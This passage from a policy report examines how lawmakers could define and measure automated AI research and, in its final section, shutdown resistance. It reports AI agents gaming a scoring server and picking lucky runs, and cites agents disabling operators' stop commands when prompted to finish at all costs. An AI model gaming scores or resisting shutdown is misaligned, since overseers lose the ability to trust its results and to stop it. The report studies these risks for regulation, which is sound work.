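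A law could instead base its trigger on how much faster AI is improving. This is closest to what worries governments, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which tasks count as research. But progress also speeds up when a company buys more chips or hires more people, so someone has to estimate how much of the speedup came from AI.

Lawmakers would also have to specify what is speeding up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which, during a normal year, a company triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give a ninefold gain in "effective" computing. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

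9 × 9 = 81-fold

If the company's computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain (81/3). That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. On the simple assumption that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

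Ajeya Cotra of METR reasons in much the same way, and adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that AI would have to speed up researchers about tenfold to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about fivefold and disputes an Anthropic estimate that implied roughly 40-fold. So a statute that applied when AI "doubles the speed of AI research" could take effect much earlier if a court read that as the speed of the researchers rather than the speed of overall progress.

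A speed-up test also misses a company whose progress stays steady while its staff lose track of how its models are made.

### Asking who decides

A definition based on human decisions is meant to catch that loss of understanding. The British draft's test of "material autonomy" and the Beijing statement's demand for human approval and assistance both take this approach. This kind of definition doesn't depend on whether automation speeds up progress.

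The weakness is that people can approve research without controlling it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. They are most concerned about the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap, because AI produces more work to check while people lose the expertise to check it. It can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave extensive logs and can be monitored constantly.

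AI research could also become dangerously fast while people still make every important decision. Anthropic describes a future in which people set the research directions and judge the results, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. A definition based only on whether people are in charge would not cover that company.

### Replacing a researcher

The remaining approach is to ask whether AI could do the job of a researcher with a stated level of skill. Karnofsky's tripwire, which covers all the tasks of a top company's main research teams, is one example. Testers can apply this kind of definition to a model before a company starts using the model, so it can give earlier notice than a definition based on changes in how the company operates.

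A definition based on replacing human researchers fits badly with how AI abilities develop. A model can be far better than any person at making code run faster but still be poor at choosing goals. Such a model fully replaces nobody, though it may do most of the work everybody used to do. The job also changes, because once AI writes the code, a junior researcher mostly reviews it. Testers then have to decide whether the model must be able to do the old job or the new one.

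The level of skill matters just as much, because AI may match an entry-level researcher well before it matches a whole research department. Anthropic has used both levels.

### How Anthropic moved its line

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. It did have one for models that could replicate and adapt without people, and reaching it automatically required stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing and added one for AI research. A model would reach the new threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling. In March 2025 the company made the first condition a lower level and the second a higher one.

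By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models had reached the lower threshold. On 10 February, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the version now in force has no entry-level threshold.

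Anthropic gave a different reason for the rewrite. Earlier versions had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The company now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Even so, Anthropic removed a threshold at about the time it started to matter, which is much easier to do with a voluntary policy than with a statute.

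Anthropic then made two smaller revisions. In April it clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed much more without AI. That makes sense for a warning about runaway acceleration, but it leaves out a laboratory that needs AI researchers just to maintain its usual pace, where people might have little idea how the work was done.

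### What the current policy requires

Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is dramatic acceleration, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did without it over at least three generations of models.
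- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Reaching the threshold doesn't automatically stop training. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans to do unusually ambitious security research, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and outperform the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses in its safeguards. It would publish the results in risk reports, subject to outside review.

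The policy sets a much higher standard for the industry as a whole. Developers should be able to make a strong case that neither a state-backed team nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard on its own, but it does promise to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will hold back until it can make that case or loses the lead. If all its competitors at this level have strong safeguards, it will hold back until its own are at least as good. In any other situation it may pause but isn't committed to it.

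### Whether anyone has reached a threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November, in a revised prospectus for its share sale, that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration that the company expects. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

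Outside reviewers had already wondered whether the company was late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, while the policy requires a factor of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra, who had not seen the private evidence, concluded in early November that it had.

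Outsiders cannot fully check the decision. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. A threshold based on expectations has the advantage of applying earlier, but whether it has been met depends on the company's own forecasts. A law that copied the word "expect" would need to give officials access to those forecasts.

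OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written policies that cover AI improving AI. Clymer and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, which describes the risk as "the misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". Such misuse could let somebody obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. This policy defines the capability as speeding up AI progress, but "misuse" suggests theft or reckless use. It fits less well when a company's own staff use its models as intended and gradually lose control of the results. Altman has described OpenAI's aim in terms of replacing researchers. Fist and colleagues report that he wants a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, but this target doesn't commit OpenAI to doing anything when it succeeds.

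### Five hard cases

The four definitions differ on whether practices that exist or could soon exist count as automated AI research. The table shows how each definition would classify each practice.

| Practice | Share of work | Speed-up | Human decisions | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant writes most of a laboratory's code and people review it | Yes | Only if progress accelerates | No, if the review is real | No |
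| An agent runs 1,000 experiments that a person approved in one click | Probably | Only if progress accelerates | Depends on what the person understood | No, unless it could also choose the aims |
| A program searches for better model designs | Yes, for that task | Rarely | Arguable | No |
| A system improves its own prompts and tools but not its weights | Unclear | Yes, if the gains are large enough | Yes, if nobody approves the changes | Yes, if the improved system can do the job |
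| A company buys automated research from another | Depends whose work counts | Yes, if measured at the buyer | Depends who approves it | Unclear if the test compares AI with the buyer's own staff |

AI developers routinely use coding assistants, and a law that banned them would stop nearly all frontier AI development. It is less clear whether people really review the assistants' work. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. If Anthropic removed that bottleneck by letting Claude do all the reviewing, people would lose much of their control, even though the share of code written by AI might not change.

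When a person approves a thousand of an agent's experiments in one click, the number of experiments matters less than their variety. Reading the plans at a minute each would take nearly 17 hours, so the person can't have considered each one. The approval is a formality if the agent wrote a thousand unrelated designs, but if the experiments all test the same design at different settings, the person has made a single decision and may understand it well. A law could require a person to approve each distinct aim or design and record the reasons.

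Researchers were automating the search for model designs before today's language models existed. A program proposes many designs, trains a small version of each, and keeps the ones that score best. People choose only the range of designs and how to score them. The British draft might cover these searches, since it lists selecting architectures as research and nobody approves each design in advance. A definition that includes them would have applied for years to systems that nobody lost control of. A better test would be whether the system can change the range or the scoring method, because then it is setting the direction of the research.

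Rules about training don't easily cover a system that rewrites its own prompts and tools, because no training takes place. Many such changes are trivial, such as an agent saving notes for its next session. But an agent might also rewrite the software that divides research among thousands of its copies, which could matter more than another round of training. The model's weights would stay the same, so a regulator that tested only the model would see no difference. The regulator would have to test the whole system and retest it after major changes.

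A company could avoid several definitions at once by buying research from another company. Suppose a small developer dismisses most of its researchers and rents AI agents from a larger one. A replacement test that compares AI with the buyer's own research staff gets easier to pass as the staff shrinks. The seller might not count the work either, because the work improves another company's models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose tracking a company's headcount and the share of its research spending that goes to capital instead of people. Those figures could reveal the change at the buyer if rented agents count as capital rather than as an outside service. Lawmakers could close the gap by making both companies responsible for the work.

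### Too early or too late

Ordinary practice already meets the broad definitions. Fist and colleagues' wider definition covers any use of AI to speed up AI research, and AI already writes most of the code in at least one leading laboratory. A pause triggered by such a definition would start on the day the law took effect. Some people want an immediate pause, but a law could require one without a trigger.

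A narrow definition, by contrast, can apply too late. Anthropic reported dramatic acceleration while its newest public model was still not close to replacing its researchers, so a law that required full replacement would not yet have applied. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the argument in an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

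How much time would be left after that depends on whether acceleration compounds. Cotra calculates that if it does, extending the current trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate that each round of improvement would be smaller than the last, in which case a late trigger would do much less harm. Lawmakers can't settle that dispute, but they can choose whether to risk pausing too early or too late. Waiting for full replacement is safe only if the second estimate is right.

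An intermediate threshold is hard to apply, as Anthropic found when it set one at automating the work of entry-level researchers. The company could easily tell that its models were below the threshold when they were far from it, but could hardly tell once they came close. Anthropic now writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would combine several measures, since none is reliable alone. They would be especially concerned if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-produced research.

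The best intermediate line for a law that stops training is probably the point at which people no longer understand the research they approve. Clymer and colleagues already want developers to understand the safety-critical details of how their models are trained and tested, even when AI does most of the work. An inspector could check this by asking the responsible staff to explain, without AI help, why a training run used the methods it did and what would have made them stop it.

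## Measuring how far AI research is automated

Interviews with staff could show whether people at one company still understood one training run. Regulators also need repeatable measurements to follow automation over time and compare companies. Researchers have tested models on set tasks, timed people working with different models, and tracked how quickly new models improve. By December 2026, AI could finish well-specified jobs that take a person about a week, and at least one company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But models were still weak at work where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like.

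### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, H is the time horizon, and b is how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half, so a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model itself may need far less time.

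Succeeding half the time is a low standard for unsupervised work. If b were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time at three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only at tasks of about seven minutes. A law based on time horizons would therefore have to specify both a task length and a success rate.

In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 soon afterwards, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Citing The Information, a technology news site, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take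 a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

The post *METR Time Horizons* explains that the old doubling time of seven months means growth of 3.3 times a year, while one of three and a half months means about tenfold growth. If the 3.6-month rate continued, models would go from one-week tasks to six-month projects in about 17 months.

The margin of error is very wide, though. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that range spans 13 months of progress, so a regulator relying on the test could be off by more than a year. Cotra explains that the interval was so wide because the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks. Few of them were very long, and for the long ones METR had often guessed how long a person would need. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues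 (2026) still warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The original tasks also had little to do with AI research. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, 66 of the 170 tasks were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, and only seven were complex AI research tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-thirty-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs, so the problem affects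 older models more than current ones.

A computer scores most of these tasks, which can make the models look more capable than they are. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark.

In November, METR added tasks that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, which is part of METR's job. METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects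 of an employee, though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

### Tests of research engineering

Other tests use AI research itself. Anthropic has given successive models the same task of speeding up the training of an AI model. Fist and colleagues report that the models now do significantly better than people given the same time limit.

The time limit affects whether AI agents or people do better. METR (2026) notes that on earlier research tests, agents beat people when both had small budgets but fell behind when both had large ones. Agents quickly find the improvements they can and then stop improving their results, while people keep making progress. METR therefore proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to give better value than AI. A model that gave better value than people at every budget would have automated that kind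 of research.

METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest resembles real work at AI companies more than most tests do, and companies have adopted at least one method that a contestant invented for it. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave several models the March 2026 record, a run of about 86 seconds, and had them try to beat it.

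After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000. A $3,000 horizon corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs, because the agents had picked lucky runs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the contest's organisers would accept only about 70% of them.

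These results are from July, and models have improved since. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did well on a version of the NanoGPT contest. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The expenditure horizon has two advantages for a regulator. It includes the cost of chips, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's runs, and its result is in money, which is easy to interpret. But it works only where researchers can express progress as a number, and METR doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic has trained its models on the contest.

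### Research without a set method

Claude agents designed the experiments in Anthropic's April 2026 safety project. Its two widely quoted results, 97% for the AI and 23% for two human researchers, are easy to misread.

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model to label pairs of chatbot answers according to which was better, and trained a larger model on those labels. The weak teacher made mistakes, so the question was how much of the larger model's ability a good training method could bring out anyway. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

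PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the larger model does when it learns from correct labels. Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%. A student with a PGR of 0.23 then gets 64.6% right, and one with a PGR of 0.97 gets 79.4%. The AI's best method closed 97% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, but that gap might be small. The 97% is therefore not a success rate, nor is it a "performance improvement", as Fist and colleagues describe it.

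The two sides did not have equal resources either. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods that others had published. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days, totaling 800 hours, and could invent their own methods. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents had about seven times as many hours. But the 800 hours cost only about $18,000, or $22 an hour including computing.

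The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked. Some used this to try many random starting points and keep the one that scored highest, which raises a score without improving the method. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs instead of predicting whether they worked. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries, according to its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

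A fairer test is to try the methods on new problems. The agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was about twice what people had achieved. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic tested only one method, in a simple form, so this is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail at scale.

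People chose the problem, wrote the scoring rules, and also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored less than three times the human result, compared with more than four times with them.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can do research when people give it a score to raise. Anthropic says it chose the problem because it is unusually well suited to automation, and that most safety research is much less tidy. Anthropic has since had Claude train models by itself, again to raise scores, this time on public benchmarks for faults such as deception.

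Wen and colleagues expect that the main job left for people will be designing the tests used to judge results. If they are right, AI could design every experiment at a company while its staff still decide what counts as success. A law that measured automation by the share of experiments designed by AI would classify that company as fully automated.

### Productivity trials and surveys

Researchers at AI companies use AI all day rather than leaving models to solve tidy problems alone, so the practical question is how much more those researchers get done. The obvious way to find out is a randomised trial in which people may use AI on some tasks but not on others.

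In early 2025, METR ran a trial comparing software developers' work with and without AI and found that AI slowed them down. Its later data point to a speed-up, but METR (2026) reported that the trial had become less reliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. It concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low and that it lacked data on the keenest AI users, who matter most for measuring how far research is automated. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part. As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this method will become less reliable as regulators come to need it more.

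METR has since tried a design that avoids this problem by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning which model they use. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives a model extra training, using either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, so it was about 1.8 times as fast.

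The pilot was small, used a single task, and compared two models with each other, so it didn't measure how much faster either model made researchers than working without AI. But a regulator could repeat it with each new model, comparing it with the previous one, and multiply the results. If three successive models each made researchers 1.8 times as fast, the total speedup would be nearly sixfold, provided that the gains multiply and the task remains typical of researchers' work.

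Surveys are cheaper but much less reliable. Respondents to a METR survey estimated that AI made them about twice as fast, while Anthropic's staff estimated about four times, and both organisations urged caution about these figures. People may report how much faster they do a task rather than how much more valuable their work has become, which matters more. According to METR (2026), the two measures differ partly because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before.

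Survey results also depend on how a company asks the question. Four of 18 people at Anthropic thought that an early Mythos model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its tools. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report criticised a similar survey for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If a legal pause depended on such a survey, employees' answers would determine whether their own company had to stop work.

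### What companies could count

More task scores probably won't settle the argument among the experts in *When AI Builds AI*, because both sides accept that scores are rising but disagree about how much work will be left for people. Information from inside AI companies would help more, particularly on how they use their chips and how often people check AI's work, but very little of it is public.

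A company could report what share of its experimental computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. This share is harder to inflate than a count of tasks, because chips are scarce and a company won't use many of them on trivial tasks. But it is hard to tell who designed an experiment when a researcher suggests the idea and an agent works out the details. During its assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR planned a related check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

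Companies could also record how often people review AI's work, how long they spend on it, and how often they reject it. Anthropic says its contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Unless people spend more time on review, each line gets an eighth as much review time as before.

A falling rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the AI has improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading the code. An inspector could tell which by planting known faults in the code and counting how many the reviewers catch. This test would be fairly easy to run, and it would measure the loss of understanding that the law mainly addresses.

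### From tasks to speed

A company might report that AI does 90% of its research tasks, but lawmakers need to know how much faster that makes the research. Amdahl's law gives a formula for this. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The first term in the brackets is the time people still need and the second is the time AI needs. With s = 20 and f = 0.5, the work takes 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525 of the original time, so it goes 1.9 times as fast.

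| Share of work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 20 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

Most of the speed-up comes as f approaches 100%. Automating the first half of the work doesn't quite double the speed, while going from 90% to 99% adds nearly ten to the multiplier. Small errors in measuring f therefore matter a great deal near full automation. If an inspector can only place f between 85% and 95%, research could be anywhere from 5.2 to 10.3 times as fast.

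The right threshold also depends on how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress, which is unsettled. Redwood Research estimates five times as fast, and Cotra estimates ten. If AI does its share of the work 20 times as fast as humans (s = 20), it would have to do 84% of the work to reach Redwood's figure and 95% to reach Cotra's. A threshold of 90% would therefore be too late on Redwood's estimate and too early on Cotra's.

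All this assumes that f is a share of the time the work used to take, which companies don't usually report. If f is set to 80%, Anthropic's figure for the share of code written by AI, the speed-up would be 4.2. But if coding used to take only 40% of researchers' time, AI would be doing 32% of the original work, and the speed-up would be 1.4. Time spent checking the AI's output reduces the gain further.

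Time spent waiting also limits the speedup. If a project spends 40% of its time on training runs that AI can't shorten, f can't exceed 0.6, so with s = 20 research goes at most 2.3 times as fast, even if AI automates every human task.

The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes people keep doing the same mix of work. Suppose coding took half of researchers' time, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. A reader made this point in a comment on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher. Anthropic's code output has risen eightfold, so either its researchers have found ways to substitute quickly written code for other work, such as trying an idea instead of debating it, or much of the new code has little value. Kwa thinks that, under standard economic assumptions,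 coding agents alone have probably made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

### Whether models are improving faster

Regulators could avoid counting tasks altogether and look at the results. If automation is speeding up research, new models should be improving faster.

Epoch AI's capability index combines 37 benchmarks (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). The index has risen faster since 2024, but Fist and colleagues found no further acceleration in it as of August 2026. By contrast, Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, showed the company's Mythos models on a new, steeper trend.

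Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch's index, which partly explains the difference. From Anthropic's data, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

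Whether a study finds that AI progress is accelerating can depend on the benchmark it uses. The only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration was WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Companies haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that sort of problem, which may be why progress on it has stayed steady.

Pretraining loss shows the sharpest change. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, one up to February 2026 and the other after it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, a sevenfold increase in the rate of improvement.

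Some of the apparent acceleration could come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. After GPT-4, OpenAI also began splitting text into larger tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the graph would understate its progress before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration.

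### Why faster progress doesn't prove automation

Even if all these measures showed a clear acceleration, something other than automation could have caused it. A company can also speed up its research by adding chips and staff or by discovering a fruitful new method. Reinforcement learning, for example, produced a burst of progress from 2024 that had little to do with AI doing research.

The timing of the drop in OpenAI's loss also fits gw's explanation that delayed human research and unused computing power caused it. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and the drop began around March 2026, when it released the first model to benefit from that backlog. Large training runs take about three or four months, so there was time for larger runs to follow. Cotra and Denain's data can't rule out this explanation, because delayed human work and new AI work would produce the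 same curve.

METR had far better evidence at Anthropic. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

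If that guess is right, a law triggered when the pace of progress doubles would apply to Anthropic, but one triggered when AI makes progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be would not. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore made progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

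The acceleration also came before full automation. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought. He sees it as weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power could later slow it.

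An experiment could separate the causes better than any trend line. A company could give its newest model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a few months before the others, then compare what they achieved. This would slow the company somewhat, and the comparison would be less clear if teams shared ideas. Companies are unlikely to volunteer, but a regulator could require the experiment as a condition of a licence.

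### Which measures could carry legal weight

None of these measures is reliable enough to trigger an automatic pause in training. The time horizon has the longest public record, but its margin of error is equivalent to more than a year of progress, and it leaves out most of the judgement that research requires. Capability trends and pretraining loss can show that progress is accelerating but not why, and only after the research behind it has been done. Productivity trials can identify a cause, but so far only for small tasks.

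A statute could still use such numbers if it specified how sure officials have to be. Given METR's estimate that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, officials could be confident that it had passed a threshold of 1.4, but the odds that it had passed 2 would be close to even. Anthropic was in roughly the same position relative to a threshold of 2 in August, when it publicly reported that AI had sped up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that it had already reached a higher figure than 2. The law should therefore either set a lower threshold or make the company prove that it is below the threshold.

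Task tests are best suited to starting an investigation. A regulator could run them on every frontier model and open an inquiry once a model could, for example, complete half of the month-long research projects it was given. A false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary inspection, so the tests' imprecision would be tolerable. Testers would need access to unreleased models and some assurance that the models were performing as well as they could.

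The decision to halt training should rest mainly on company records. Logs of who approved an experiment, how long they spent reviewing it and whether they ever rejected one are ordinary business evidence, which courts handle routinely. The logs would show whether people still direct the research, which is a better reason to halt training than a trend reaching a certain level. Companies could fake the approvals, but interviews and planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them would make that harder.

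METR's work at Anthropic shows that a small team can do this sort of inspection, but also shows the weaknesses of a voluntary one. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so a regulator would want other experts to see it. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and that one member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A government inspector with a legal right to the data would be in a stronger position, but would have to be there permanently, because at the current doubling rate the length of task AI can complete grows by about 60% in the eleven weeks METR spent on its assessment.

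## Resisting shutdown: definition, tests and incidents

AI companies automate some of their research every day, so an inspector can study records of it. There may be no records of a model resisting shutdown, because it can resist only when somebody tries to stop it, and perhaps nobody has tried. Lawmakers therefore have to decide what they want to know about a model: whether it could avoid being stopped, how often it would, or whether it ever has.

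### Ability, tendency and incident

An AI system resists shutdown when its actions prevent, delay or evade an attempt by authorised people to stop it. A model has the ability to resist if it can do this when testers ask it to try. Its propensity is how often it does this under stated conditions without being asked. An incident is a known occasion on which a model resisted shutdown. A model with the ability may rarely use it, and a single incident is weak evidence of how AI systems behave in general.

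A model can become more able to resist shutdown while becoming less inclined to do so. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far, but said it was also better at working around restrictions because it was better at programming and hacking. A legal trigger based on ability would have been more likely to apply to this model than to its predecessor, while one based on tendency would probably have been less likely to apply.

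The 2026 bills conflate a system's ability to resist shutdown, the rate at which it resists, and actual incidents of resistance. The Sanders and Casar documents name an ability, the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident, and none of the bills sets a rate.

Researchers don't agree on a definition. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares several. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues wanted systems that tolerate being altered or turned off, don't deceive their programmers, repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to stop them as they develop. Elliott Thornley's 2024 definition is narrower. It requires an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The competence condition rules out a system that never does anything, which would meet the other conditions. Thorstad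 drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since a system about to do great harm perhaps should ask someone to stop it.

### Where the definition strains

If a user tells an agent to finish a job at all costs and the agent disables the operator's stop command, that is shutdown resistance, because the user's wording doesn't cancel the operator's authority. But it is poor evidence of how the model usually behaves, and a rate measured with "at all costs" in the prompt shouldn't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that self-preserving sabotage dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the goal, and that businesses hardly ever write prompts that do.

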